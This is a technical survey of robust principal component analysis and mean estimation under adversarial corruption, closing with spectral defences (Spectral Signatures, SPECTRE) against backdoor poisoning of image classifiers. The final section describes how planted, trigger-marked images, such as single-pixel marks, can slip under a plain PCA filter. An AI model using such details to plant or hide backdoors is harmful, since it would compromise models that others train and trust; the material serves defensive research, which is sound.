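A family of distributions can also be defined by its shape rather than its tails. Novikov, Steurer and Tiegel (2023), in *Robust Mean Estimation Without Moments for Symmetric Distributions*, study elliptical distributions. Each point is the centre plus a uniformly random direction, multiplied by a random length and stretched by a fixed matrix. The length may have such heavy tails that the mean and covariance do not exist. The centre still exists, and the scatter matrix, which describes the stretching, replaces the covariance. If the scatter matrix is known, the centre can be estimated with error of order ε√log(1/ε), as in the Gaussian case. If it is unknown, the algorithms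 need more data and time to approach this accuracy. One polynomial-time version has error of order ε^(3/4), or about 0.03 at ε = 1%, ignoring constants.

Ozminkowski and colleagues report a related result by Novikov for estimating the covariance of elliptical data without moment bounds, provided the effective rank is large. The effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance, must exceed a constant times log d. In the example it is 149/50, or about 3, and log d is 4.6, so the requirement fails unless the constant is below about 0.65. A single dominant direction makes PCA easy but lowers the effective rank, so the theorem may not apply to such data.

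A theorem can also assume a property of the clean sample instead of a distribution. The most important such property is stability, which means that deleting any small fraction of the clean points barely changes their second moments. The general theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues assumes nothing else about the shape of the data. Large samples from a light-tailed family are stable with high probability, so this assumption is weaker than membership in the family. But a defender cannot verify it, because the adversary may have removed the points that would have shown the clean sample to be unstable.

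The defender can check only properties of the data in hand. Diakonikolas and Kane, for instance, prove that if the clean sample is stable with error δ and the largest variance in the corrupted data is at most 1 + λ, then the mean of the corrupted data is within O(δ + √(ελ)) of the true mean. The defender can compute λ but has to assume δ.

Geometric conditions do not involve moments. *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm by Moritz Hardt and Ankur Moitra for finding a subspace that contains all but a fraction ε of the points. The algorithm works if the subspace has dimension at most (1 − ε)d and the other points are in general position, which roughly means they have no accidental linear dependencies. The general position condition restricts the points outside the subspace, which an adversary may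 have chosen.

The algorithm of Gao and colleagues does not require even that condition. If some subspace passes very close to most of the points, the algorithm finds a subspace of somewhat larger dimension that passes within τ of somewhat fewer points. It does not bound the captured variance, because the points left out could be the ones that contribute the most variance.

| Assumed about the clean data or the geometry | Method | What it estimates |
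|---|---|---|
| Exact covariance | Basic filter in Diakonikolas and Kane | Mean |
| Largest clean variance | Filter in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* | Mean |
| Centre and a tail bound, but not the covariance | Jambulapati and colleagues | Direction of nearly maximal clean variance |
| Gaussian family with bounded eigenvalues | Ozminkowski and colleagues | Covariance |
| Stability of the clean sample, with a known centre | Diakonikolas and colleagues | Direction of nearly maximal clean variance |
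| General position | Hardt and Moitra, as described by Gao and colleagues | Subspace containing most points |
| Nothing | Gao and colleagues | Larger subspace near most points |

### Removing an unknown mean

A known centre is the easiest of these assumptions to remove. The defender pairs the points at random and replaces each pair x, y with the single point (x − y)/√2. If x and y are independent draws with mean μ and covariance Σ, their difference has mean μ − μ = 0 and covariance Σ + Σ = 2Σ. Dividing by √2 brings the covariance back to Σ, so the principal components are unchanged. Jambulapati and colleagues justify their zero-mean assumption this way, as does *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024). For a fixed list of n points, the second-moment matrix of the scaled differences, averaged over all possible pairs, is n/(n − 1) times the covariance.

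The drawback is that a difference is clean only if both of its points are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 points (1%) are planted. In the worst case, each planted point is paired with a clean one, so 100 of the 5,000 differences (2%) are corrupted. Shuffling the points randomly before pairing hardly helps, because the expected number of pairs with two planted points is only about 0.5.

This doubling halves the corruption a theorem allows. Ozminkowski and colleagues prove their result for zero-mean data with ε below 1/32, or about 3.1%, so with an unknown mean it holds only below 1/64, or about 1.6%. The number of points also halves.

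However, the planted points gain no extra influence over the covariance. In the example, the corrupted differences lie around 7.07 or −7.07 along the second coordinate, at half the squared distance of the original planted points. They make up about twice as large a share of the data, so the variance is again 1.99. The guarantee does weaken. If a theorem bounds the lost share of variance by a multiple of ε log(1/ε), raising ε from 1% to 2% increases that expression from 0.046 to 0.078.

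A defender can instead estimate the mean robustly and subtract it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) does this for the input variables of a regression and shows that the remaining error in the mean does not change the order of the final error. This is usually accurate enough for finding the first component, but detection can require more precision. If the error in the mean is bounded only to order √(λ₁ε), then with λ₁ = 50, ε = 1% and a constant of 1, it can be as large as 0.7 along a low-variance coordinate. That error alone would raise the second moment there by 0.5, about half as much as the planted points did.

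One can also estimate the second-moment matrix Σ + μμᵀ without subtracting the mean. The theorem in *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* concerns this matrix and does not require a known centre. But if the clean data in the example had a mean of 10 along the third coordinate, the second moment there would be 101, and the top eigenvector would point along the third axis instead of the first.

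### Knowing how much is corrupted

Knowing the clean mean and covariance exactly is not enough to determine what fraction of the data is corrupted. Many methods take this fraction as a separate input, including those of Jambulapati and colleagues, Diakonikolas and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues.

The role of ε is easiest to see in how Diakonikolas and colleagues estimate the clean variance along a direction. They set the largest 3ε fraction of the squared coordinates to zero and average over all points. Suppose the clean coordinates are Gaussian with variance 1 and the adversary has moved 1% of the points to a distance of 20, which raises the observed second moment to 4.99. With the correct ε of 1%, the rule zeroes 3% of the points, including all the planted ones, and the estimate is 0.85. If the defender believes ε is only 0.2%, the rule zeroes 0.6%, and the remaining planted points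 raise the estimate to 2.59. If the defender enters 5% to be safe, the rule zeroes 15%, nearly all of them clean, and the estimate falls to 0.46.

The theorems require only an upper bound on the corrupted fraction, because they also cover an adversary who replaces fewer than εn points. With a looser bound, the algorithm must tolerate a larger gap between the estimated and observed variances to avoid mistaking clean directions for corrupted ones, and this leaves more room for planted points. Setting ε to 5% when the true fraction is 1% raises ε log(1/ε) from 0.046 to 0.15.

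## Guarantees when the clean data come from a known family

Because an adversary can delete clean points, every efficient algorithm in this section requires that no small share of the clean points account for much of the variance in any direction. The assumed family of distributions determines how much variance such a share can account for, and this amount appears as the error in the theorem.

### Removing points at random

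*Principal Component Analysis with Contaminated Data* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor) gave the first high-dimensional guarantee. In its model, each clean point is a signal from an unknown k-dimensional subspace plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each of the d coordinates, and there are about as many points as coordinates. The noise puts clean points far from the origin, in directions nearly perpendicular to the signal subspace, so methods that remove distant points may discard clean points and keep corrupted ones.

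The HR-PCA algorithm runs ordinary PCA to find k candidate directions. It scores them by a trimmed variance, computed by setting the largest squared coordinates along each direction to zero before averaging. It then removes one point at random, with probability proportional to the squared length of the point's projection onto the candidate subspace, and repeats the process. Finally, it returns the candidates with the highest score.

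To see why random removal works, let Z be the sum of the squared projections of the clean points onto the candidate directions, and O the same sum for the outliers. The removed point is an outlier with probability O/(Z + O), so while O is greater than Z, each round is more likely to remove an outlier than a clean point. This can't continue for much more than 2εn rounds, because the outliers would run out. In some round, therefore, the clean points contribute at least half of the variance along the candidate directions. The algorithm cannot identify that round, but the trimmed score ensures that its final choice is not much worse than that round's candidates.

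The theorem assumes that the signal has mean zero and light tails, that its distribution is spherically symmetric before an unknown linear map stretches it, and that its total variance grows without limit as n and d grow. HR-PCA then captures a positive share of the signal variance for every ε below one half, and this share approaches 1 as ε approaches 0. The bound is modest for realistic values of ε. It is about 53% of the signal variance for a Gaussian signal with ε = 1% and the paper's suggested amount of trimming.

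### The filter and why it works

The 2020 algorithm of Jambulapati and colleagues lowers the weights of many points at once instead of removing one at a time. Each point xᵢ starts with weight wᵢ = 1/n. A round consists of four steps:

1. Find the top eigenvector u of the weighted second-moment matrix, which is the sum of wᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ.
2. Estimate the clean variance along u by discarding the 2ε share of the original points with the largest squared coordinates aᵢ = (u·xᵢ)² and averaging the rest.
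3. If this estimate is close to the weighted variance along u, return u.
4. Otherwise, collect the points with the largest aᵢ until their weights add up to 2ε. Multiply the weight of each point in this tail by 1 − aᵢ/a_max, where a_max is the largest of the aᵢ.

Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 points are clean, with Gaussian coordinates of variance 1 along u, and the adversary has put the other 100 at distance 20. The tail contains the 100 planted points, with aᵢ = 400, and the 100 most extreme clean points, whose aᵢ average about 8.4. One round reduces the weights of the planted points to zero. The clean points in the tail lose about 2% of their weight, or about two points' worth in total.

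The adversary can slow the filter by moving one of the planted points to distance 200. Then a_max is 40,000, and the round removes that point but only 1% of the weight of the other 99 planted points. Even so, the round removes far more weight from the planted points than from the clean ones.

Step 4 reduces the weight of point i by wᵢaᵢ/a_max, which is proportional to the point's contribution to the variance along u. A round therefore removes more weight from the outliers than from the clean points exactly when the outliers in the tail contribute more to this variance than the clean points there. The proof must show that this happens whenever the algorithm does not stop. The following outline uses simpler constants than the paper and sets discarded squares to zero instead of averaging over the rest.

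Let V be the variance of the clean data along u. Suppose that no 2ε fraction of the clean points contributes more than gV to this variance, where g is at most 1/12, and that the same holds in every other direction.

The trimmed estimate then lies between (1 − 2g)V and (1 + g)V. Any outlier that remains after trimming has a squared coordinate no larger than those of the trimmed points. At least half of the trimmed points are clean, so the remaining outliers add at most gV. The estimate omits the clean points that the adversary replaced and those lost to trimming. Together these make up at most a 3ε share of the clean data and account for at most 2gV.

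Now suppose the algorithm continues only if the weighted variance along u is more than 1 + 6g times the estimate. Whenever it continues, that variance is greater than (1 + 3g)V. The clean points contribute at most V, so the outliers contribute more than 3gV. Outliers outside the tail contribute at most gV, by the same comparison as before, so those in the tail contribute more than 2gV. The clean points in the tail contribute at most gV. Each round therefore removes more weight from outliers than from clean points.

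The outliers start with a total weight of at most ε, so the clean points lose less than ε during the run. When the algorithm stops, at most a 2ε share of the clean data is missing, including the points that the adversary replaced. The remaining clean points still have a variance of at least (1 − g)λ₁ along the true first component. The weighted variance along the returned direction u is at least as large, and the trimmed estimate shows that nearly all of it comes from clean points. Together, these bounds imply that u captures a variance of at least (1 − 8g)λ₁.

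For sub-Gaussian data, g is of order ε log(1/ε), which gives the theorem of Jambulapati and colleagues. Besides the independent draws, zero mean and tail bound with constant c described earlier, it requires n to be at least a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/(ε log(1/ε))². With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned direction captures a share of at least

1 − C ε log(1/ε)

of the top variance λ₁, where C is a fixed multiple of c. With C set to one and ε = 1%, the loss is 4.6%. In 100 dimensions, the required sample is about 47,000 points, again ignoring constants. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, no method can improve on this error by more than a logarithmic factor.

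But setting the constant to one is optimistic. The largest 2% of the squared coordinates of a Gaussian carry about 14% of its variance, so at ε = 1%, g is 0.14 and the outline above guarantees nothing. At ε = 0.1%, g is 0.023 and the outline guarantees 82% of λ₁. A more careful proof would do better, but a defender whose data are 1% poisoned cannot use a theorem with unspecified constants to determine how much variance the answer captures.

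### Heavier tails

When the clean data have bounded fourth moments instead of sub-Gaussian tails, a few points can account for more of the variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an ε share of the points contributes at most √ε times the square root of the coordinate's average fourth power to the variance. At ε = 1%, √ε is 0.1, about twice the sub-Gaussian factor ε log(1/ε), and the ratio grows as ε shrinks.

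Kong, Somani and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem with this dependence in *Robust Meta-learning for Mixed Linear Regression with Small Batches*. They assume the clean points are independent draws from a distribution with second-moment matrix Σ that satisfies two conditions. The first is that the largest absolute eigenvalue of xxᵀ − Σ never exceeds a bound B, which limits how far out a point can lie. The second, a fourth-moment condition, limits the variance of certain quadratic functions of x to ν². For a single component, it implies that the variance of (v·x)² is at most ν² in every direction v.

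If ε is at most 1/36 and n is at least of order (dk² + (B/ν)√(kε)) log(d/(δε))/ε, their algorithm returns a k-dimensional subspace whose captured variance falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

ε(λ₁ + … + λ_k) + ν√(kε),

with probability at least 1 − δ. With k = 1, ν = λ₁, ε = 1% and the constant set to one, the loss is 0.01 + 0.1, or 11% of λ₁. For Gaussian coordinates, ν is √2 times λ₁, which would make the loss 15%.

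A small example shows why the √ε term is unavoidable. Suppose two coordinates take the values 1 and −1 at random, except that in one of them 1% of the points have a squared value of 11. That coordinate has variance 1.1, and the other has variance 1. The standard deviation of the squared values is about 1, so ν is of order one. An adversary can replace the unusual 1% with ordinary points, making the two coordinates indistinguishable. An algorithm can then do no better than return the diagonal, which loses half of the extra 0.1 in variance. Kong and colleagues prove a lower bound of order ν√(kε) that holds even with unlimited data, provided k is at least 16 and the dimension is sufficiently high.

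Their method is also a filter, but it tests the data differently. It projects the points onto the current top k directions, computes their squared lengths, and sets aside the largest and smallest 2ε share. If this lowers the mean by no more than a threshold, the filter leaves the data unchanged. Otherwise it draws a random cutoff and puts back the points below it, so that a point's chance of removal is proportional to how far its squared length exceeds the trimmed mean, as in step 4 above. The threshold is 48(εm + ν√(kε)), where m is the trimmed mean. With k = m = ν = 1 and ε = 1%, it equals 5.3, so the filter removes nothing until the outliers have raised a variance of 1 to more than 6. Using the proof's constants in practice would therefore leave a great deal of corruption in the data.

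Kong and colleagues' filter still improves substantially on random removal. They adapt the later and best-known method of the HR-PCA type to their setting and get an error of order √ε(λ₁ + … + λ_k) + νkε^(1/4). With the same numbers as before and constants set to one, this error is 42% of λ₁, compared with 11% for their filter. In their simulations, the filter removed more outliers and fewer clean points than HR-PCA and performed almost as well as a method given the identities of the corrupted points.

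Heavy-tailed data do not have bounded support, but a defender can sometimes impose a bound. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* studies how to recover a signal from noisy squared measurements, a fraction of which an adversary may have changed. The direction of the signal is the top eigenvector of a certain covariance matrix. The algorithm cuts off vectors beyond a certain length and then applies the filter of Kong and colleagues. A cutoff that is too low changes the top eigenvector, and one that is too high weakens the filter. Choosing the cutoff well requires an upper bound on the noise relative to the signal strength.

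### Stability in place of a distribution

The proof of the filter used the clean distribution only to bound the variance that a small share of the points can carry. The stability condition of Diakonikolas and colleagues assumes such a bound directly. To state it exactly, give each clean point x a weight w(x) between 0 and 1, with average weight at least 1 − ε, and let Σ_w be the weighted second-moment matrix, divided by the average weight. The clean data are (ε, γ)-stable with respect to a matrix Σ if, for every such choice of weights and every direction v,

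(1 − γ)vᵀΣv ≤ vᵀΣ_w v ≤ (1 + γ)vᵀΣv.

A weight of 0 deletes a point and a weight of 1 keeps it, so under this condition, deleting any ε fraction of the points changes the variance in each direction by at most a fraction γ.

Before any deletion, the variance along v is at most (1 + γ)vᵀΣv. After an ε share of the points is deleted, the remaining points still contribute at least (1 − ε)(1 − γ)vᵀΣv to the original average. The deleted points therefore contributed at most (2γ + ε)vᵀΣv, which is the bound the filter needs. The argument does not require the points to be independent draws or to come from any distribution, so it applies to a fixed list of clean points.

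The general theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues requires the clean points that remain after the attack to be (20ε, γ)-stable with respect to Σ, with γ greater than 20ε but below a small constant. Given the data, ε and γ, the algorithm returns, with probability at least 0.99, a direction whose variance under Σ is at least 1 − O(γ) times the largest. Large sub-Gaussian samples are stable with γ of order ε log(1/ε), so the theorem covers the earlier result.

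The factor of 20 weakens the guarantee in practice. At ε = 1%, the condition on the remaining clean points must still hold after any 20% of them are deleted. Deleting the most extreme 20% of a Gaussian sample along some direction lowers the variance there by 56%, so γ must be at least 0.56. At ε = 0.1%, deleting the most extreme 2% lowers the variance by 13%. As before, these figures describe the proof and not necessarily how well the algorithm performs.

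A defender can't verify that the original clean data were stable. Suppose, for example, that 9,900 of 10,000 clean points have coordinate 1 or −1 along some direction, and the other 100 have coordinate 10 or −10. The clean variance is 1.99, and the last 100 points contribute more than half of it. If an adversary replaces these 100 with points at 1 and −1, every squared coordinate becomes 1. No deletion then changes the variance, so the data look stable along this direction, even though the clean variance was nearly twice what the defender sees. Planted points can also make a stable data set look unstable.

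The remaining clean points in this example are stable, and the theorem applies to them if Σ is their own second-moment matrix. It then guarantees a direction that captures most of their variance. To get a guarantee about the original data, the defender must also assume that the adversary removed nothing important, which the assumption of a well-behaved family normally justifies.

In *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, the adversary may first shift every clean point, as long as the average size of the shifts is at most ρ in each direction, and then replace a fraction ε of the points. The shifted points may no longer be stable, but they contain a large stable subset, so existing stability-based estimators of the mean still work, with an extra error of order ρ. The paper also extends its approach to PCA.

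### Faster filtering and several components

The basic filter can be slow because the adversary can place outliers in many perpendicular directions, and each round handles only one direction. Its running time is of order nd²/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Jambulapati and colleagues also gave a faster method in 2020, but it is fast only when few eigenvalues are near λ₁, and its error is of order √(ε log(1/ε) log d). With constants set to one and ε = 1%, this error is 46% in 100 dimensions and 65% in 10,000.

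Diakonikolas and colleagues removed both drawbacks by choosing the direction at random. They multiply a random Gaussian vector by a high power of the current second-moment matrix M. This amplifies its components along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, so the result is a random mixture of the leading eigenvectors. An outlier that contributes much to a large eigenvalue can't be perpendicular to most such mixtures, though it could avoid one fixed direction. They measure progress by the sum of high powers of the eigenvalues, which on average falls by at least a fixed fraction each round.

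The returned direction has to be random as well. Suppose the clean variance is 1 throughout a large subspace and 0 outside it, and the adversary has raised the variance outside to 1. The observed second-moment matrix is then the identity, so its eigenvectors don't distinguish the clean directions from the others. A method that tests directions in a fixed order might have to test many bad ones. If the clean subspace contains most of the dimensions, a random direction captures most of the top variance with good probability, and the method can use the trimmed estimate to check whether it does.

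The resulting running time is of order nd/ε², up to logarithms. In 10,000 dimensions with ε = 1%, this is a hundredth of nd²/ε, but in 100 dimensions the two are equal. Each round removes every point beyond a random cutoff, and the algorithm needs to store only that round's direction and cutoff. A version that reads each point once therefore uses memory of order d/ε, up to logarithms. In that version, the points are independent draws from a slightly altered distribution.

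The methods above find a single direction, but most uses of PCA need several. Deflation extends them by finding one direction, projecting the data onto the space perpendicular to it, and repeating. Jambulapati and colleagues proved in 2024 that if each direction captures at least a share 1 − δ of the largest variance in the remaining space, the k directions together capture at least (1 − δ)(λ₁ + … + λ_k), so the guaranteed share does not shrink as k grows.

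The proof works by counting dimensions. Before the i-th call, the remaining space has dimension d − i + 1. The span of the top i eigenvectors has dimension i, so the two subspaces must share a direction, and every direction in that span has variance at least λᵢ. The i-th call therefore captures variance at least (1 − δ)λᵢ, and summing over the k calls gives the result. The result holds even if earlier calls returned directions far from the true eigenvectors, and it requires no gap between eigenvalues.

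Deflation is less reliable when accuracy is measured by angles. Let Δ be the allowed squared overlap with eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below (1 − Γ)λ_k. Deflation preserves this kind of accuracy, up to factors that depend on k, when Δ(λ₁/λ_k)² is at most Γ². Jambulapati and colleagues show that if this condition fails, the accuracy can deteriorate even with two components in three dimensions.

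Deflation extends the sub-Gaussian guarantee to k components, with a loss of order ε log(1/ε) and a running time k times as long. The same 2024 paper covers heavier tails. For some even p of at least 4, it assumes that the clean distribution has mean zero and that in every direction

(E|v·x|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ C_p (E(v·x)²)^(1/2).

The lost share of the variance is then of order C_p² ε^(1−2/p), provided that ε and this expression are both below small constants. The exponent again comes from a generalisation of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the variance that an ε share of the points can carry. With C_p and the other constants set to one, the loss at ε = 1% is 10% for p = 4 and 3.2% for p = 8. But C_p grows with p. Even for Gaussian data, C_p² is 1.7 at p = 4 and 3.2 at p = 8, which raises the losses to 17% and 10%. Unlike the theorem of Kong and colleagues, this one does not require bounded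 support, and its error scales with the captured variance.

### What each algorithm must be told

Besides ε, most of these algorithms need some numbers that describe the clean data.

| Method | Conditions on the clean data | Inputs besides the data | Loss at ε = 1% with constants set to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR-PCA | Low-dimensional signal with light tails, Gaussian noise, known centre | Upper bound on ε, number of components | 47% of the signal variance (from the actual constants) |
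| Filter of Jambulapati and colleagues, 2020 | Sub-Gaussian, known centre | ε, tail constant c for the stopping rule | 4.6% |
| Double filter of Kong and colleagues | Bounded support and fourth moments | ε, moment constant ν, number of components | 11% if k = 1 and ν = λ₁ |
| Fast filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues | Stability, known centre | ε, γ | γ |
| Deflation by Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024 | Bounded p-th moments, known centre | ε, γ, number of components | 10% for p = 4, 3.2% for p = 8 |

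Pairing the points, as described earlier, removes the need to know the centre. The constants c, ν and γ are harder to supply because they describe the tails, where outliers and extreme clean points look alike. If the defender sets γ too low, the algorithm may keep filtering when the excess variance comes from clean points, and it is then no longer guaranteed to remove more outliers than clean points. If γ is too high, the algorithm stops early and leaves more outliers in the data.

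### Estimating the whole covariance

Estimating the whole covariance to within Δ in every direction would also solve PCA. The top eigenvector of the estimate would capture variance of at least λ₁ − 2Δ, because the estimated variance could be too high by Δ along that eigenvector and too low by Δ along the true first component. Oliveira and Rico (2022), in *Improved covariance estimation*, achieve the best possible Δ under p-th moment bounds, up to constants. Their error from corruption is of order C_p² λ₁ε^(1−2/p), the same as for PCA. The sampling error depends on the effective rank, not the dimension, so far fewer than d points are enough for heavy-tailed data concentrated in a few directions. Pedro Abdalla and Nikita Zhivotovskiy independently obtained a matching result.

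The estimator computes a trimmed variance in every direction and then finds a matrix that agrees with all these variances. Even a finite grid fine enough to represent every direction grows exponentially with the dimension, so the method is not computationally efficient. The PCA algorithms avoid this problem by estimating the variance only along leading directions of the observed data.

Debolina Paul and co-authors proposed median-of-means PCA in 2024. As *Mean-Shift PCA by Knockoff Mean* (Li, Li and Yao, 2026) describes it, the method centres the data robustly and divides them into blocks. For a candidate subspace, it computes the average squared distance of the points to the subspace in each block and takes the median of these averages. It then adjusts the subspace step by step to reduce this median. An outlier can distort only the average of its own block, so outliers cannot make the median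 arbitrarily large as long as fewer than half of the blocks contain any. With 10,000 points and 100 outliers, guaranteeing this requires more than 200 blocks, each with fewer than 50 points. The optimisation is not convex, so the procedure may stop at a suboptimal subspace.

Li and colleagues also report an experiment in which 5% of the points come from a distribution with a shifted mean and there are as many coordinates as points. As the dimension grows, the first component from robust PCA becomes unrelated to the true one. This is consistent with the theorems above, because at ε = 5% the sub-Gaussian guarantee requires about 45 times as many points as coordinates, even with constants set to one.

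The paper's own method adds a second, artificial shift to some of the points and runs PCA again. Large eigenvalues caused by a shifted mean change, while those of the clean covariance stay nearly the same, so the method discards the ones that changed. It recovers the first component in this experiment, but its theory assumes that the original shift has a random direction independent of the clean data, so it doesn't cover an adversary who picks the direction after seeing the data.

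### Recent results and an open question

Before 2020, polynomial-time algorithms for estimating the covariance of corrupted data assumed more than sub-Gaussian tails. Some required certifiable moment bounds, meaning that an efficient algorithm can find a single proof that the bound holds in every direction. The standard kind is a sum-of-squares proof, which expresses the bound minus the moment as a sum of squared polynomials, so the difference cannot be negative. The filter of Jambulapati and colleagues avoided this requirement for PCA, but the requirement remained for other tasks. In 2025, Ilias Diakonikolas, Samuel Hopkins, Ankit Pensia and Stefan Tiegel proved that every sub-Gaussian distribution has such proofs. Algorithms designed for certifiable distributions therefore apply to all sub-Gaussian data.

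Less is known when only a few moments are bounded. *Some open problems in robust statistics (and friends)* (University of Washington, December 2025) describes a gap in mean estimation. If the k-th moment is at most 1 in every direction, the best possible error is of order ε^(1−1/k), but all known efficient algorithms have error of order √ε when k is a constant. For k = 4 and ε = 1%, these rates are about 0.03 and 0.1.

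In the earlier example, the adversary added 10 to the second coordinate of 1% of the points. The large fourth moment along that coordinate would reveal the attack to a defender who knew which direction to check, but searching all directions for a large fourth moment is computationally hard. A strengthened form of the small-set expansion hypothesis, a conjecture that certain small clusters in graphs are hard to detect, implies that no efficient algorithm can close the gap. However, according to the University of Washington list, the 2025 certifiability result makes the problem easy if k can grow polynomially with the dimension.

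This obstacle does not apply to the captured-variance guarantees. An attack on PCA has to create a large second moment in some direction, and an eigenvector computation finds that direction efficiently, so the 2024 deflation result achieves an error of order ε^(1−2/p) in polynomial time from moment bounds alone. The open question matters to a defender who also needs an accurate mean, or who wants to find planted points in directions where the variance is small.

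Iakovidis and Pensia (2026), in *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, correct an error in earlier work on estimating means with few nonzero coordinates. A filter for this problem needs a form of stability adapted to sparse directions. Earlier papers claimed this stability for all sub-Gaussian data, but they applied the Hanson–Wright concentration inequality to distributions it does not cover, so their proof was valid only for Gaussian data. Iakovidis and Pensia prove stability for sub-Gaussian distributions with identity covariance. They also reduce the running time from order d⁴ to roughly d² when the number of nonzero coordinates is small.

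For heavy-tailed data, *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* shows that its truncated data are stable when the sample size is a large enough polynomial in the dimension. It is still unknown whether they are also stable when the sample size is roughly proportional to the dimension, a case of practical interest. If they are, the fast filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues would solve the problem in nearly linear time. For now, only the slower filter of Kong and colleagues is proven to work at that sample size.

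## Spectral filtering of poisoned training sets

The algorithms in the previous section return a good direction but may leave planted points in the data if those points hardly affect that direction. Someone who trains a model on untrusted data usually wants to find the planted points. Spectral filtering does this with PCA, removing the points that contribute most to a direction of suspiciously large variance.

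Earlier security work examined attacks on PCA itself. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied how an adversary could poison monitors that use PCA to learn what normal network traffic looks like, so that later attacks go unnoticed. Its defence replaced ordinary PCA with a robust version.

### From representation to retraining

The Spectral Signatures defence of Tran and colleagues uses a trained network's representations of the training examples. For each label, it subtracts the mean representation and scores each example by its squared coordinate along the first principal component. It then removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network.

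The defender must supply an upper bound on the number of planted examples. The rule removes 1.5 times that many examples from every label, since the defender does not know which label the attacker chose. With ten labels and a bound of 500, it removes 7,500 examples. At least 7,000 of those are clean, which is 14% of the clean data in a data set with 50,000 clean images.

A lemma explains why the scores can separate the two groups. For a single label, let D be the distribution of the clean representations and W that of the planted ones, with means μ_D and μ_W, and let ε be the share of planted examples. Suppose that neither distribution has variance above σ² in any direction. If

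‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold t works along the first component of the mixture: less than a share ε of the clean points lie farther than t from the overall mean, and less than a share ε of the planted points lie closer.

The proof splits the covariance of the mixture into three parts. With Δ = μ_D − μ_W, it equals

(1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms together contribute at most σ² in any direction, while the last contributes nearly 6σ² along Δ when ε is small. The first principal component must therefore point mostly along Δ, and the two means are at least 2σ/√ε apart along that component. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction ε of either group lies farther than σ/√ε from its own mean in this direction, so the groups barely overlap.

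Tran and colleagues state the lemma for every ε below one half, but it does not hold over that whole range. The score measures distance from the overall mean, which moves towards the midpoint between the groups as ε grows. The argument holds for ε up to about 6% if a slightly sharper inequality is used, but at 30% some distributions satisfy the lemma's condition and still overlap too much for its conclusion to hold.

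The condition is also hard to meet. At ε = 1% the means must be 24.5σ apart, and at 5% they must be 11σ apart. Because σ² is the largest variance in any direction, a single high-variance direction raises the required separation in every direction. In the earlier example with variance 50 along one coordinate and planted points shifted by 10 along another, the squared distance is 100, but the lemma requires 30,000. A finite-sample version for bounded representations raises the constant from 6 to 10 and needs on the order of d log n/ε examples.

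Even the paper's main example attack does not meet the lemma's condition. That experiment added 500 aeroplane images labelled as birds to 5,000 clean images, which moved the mean representation by 6.19. The means of the planted and clean images were therefore about 68 apart, a squared distance of about 4,600. The clean variance along the first component was about 285, so the lemma requires a squared distance of about 18,800. The defence still worked in most of the tests, so the lemma is better read as an explanation of the mechanism than as a guarantee for these experiments.

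The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 5,000 training examples for each of ten labels. Tran and colleagues planted marked images equal to 5% or 10% of the target label's examples, for eight pairs of source and target labels. Before filtering, the networks gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of marked test images. After one round of removal and retraining, this rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. In the worst case, the filter missed 57 of 250 planted images, too few to recreate the backdoor.

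The filter also worked when cats and dogs shared one label, which increases the clean variance. It left at most 6 planted images in each of those runs. The lengths of the representations, by contrast, did not separate the groups well.

### Whitening before scoring

The filter depends on the planted examples producing the largest variance. Hayase and colleagues showed that this condition can easily fail. In their main example, the attacker marks each planted image by altering a single pixel, and the attack starts to work at about 64 planted images. The plain PCA filter removes the backdoor at 512 planted images but fails below about 256. Between about 64 and 256, the attack succeeds despite the filter, which may even help the attacker by discarding clean images.

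Their method, SPECTRE, brings out planted points in quiet directions by whitening, as in the earlier calculation. It has four steps:

1. Project the representations for the target label onto their top k principal components.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean data with a robust method.
3. Whiten all the data with these estimates.
4. Score the whitened points and remove the highest scores, again 1.5 times the assumed number of planted examples.

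The second step uses a robust fourth-moment estimator of the kind mentioned earlier, which relies on the clean data being close to Gaussian. In each round, it searches the whitened data for a quadratic function of the points, such as a squared coordinate, that varies much more than it would for a Gaussian, and removes the points where that function takes extreme values. Once the covariance has been estimated, a variance filter estimates the mean. The guarantee for the covariance again requires about d²/ε² points.

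Real training sets are far too small for this guarantee. The CIFAR-10 representations have 4,096 coordinates, so at ε = 5% the formula requires nearly seven billion points, but there are only 5,000 images per label. The first step projects the representations for this reason, but 5,000 points are still too few. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they would be enough only for k up to 3, while Hayase and colleagues considered values up to 100.

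If k is too small, the projection can lose the planted direction, and if it is too large, it includes directions in which the clean data have heavy tails, which distort the estimate. Across the attacks tested, k = 20 removed 76.5% of the planted examples on average but none in the worst case. SPECTRE therefore tries many values. For each one, it removes the suspects, whitens all the data with the covariance of the remaining points, and computes the average score. It keeps the k with the highest average, since a successful removal should make the planted points stand out. Choosing k this way removed 98.2% of the planted examples on average and 87.1% in the worst case. The same average also identified the attacked label in every test where the attack had succeeded more than a third of the time.

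The score itself is a weighted average of a point's squared coordinates along the principal components of the whitened data. A component with variance s gets a weight proportional to

exp(α(s − 1)/(s_max − 1)),

where s_max is the largest variance. If α is zero, all components count equally and the score is the squared length divided by k. If α is very large, only the top component counts. SPECTRE uses α = 4, which gives the top component about 55 times the weight of a component with variance 1. The compromise helps because planted points may differ from clean ones in one direction or in several. In one test with 500 planted images, scoring by the top component alone missed 118 of them, scoring by length missed 3, and α = 4 missed none.

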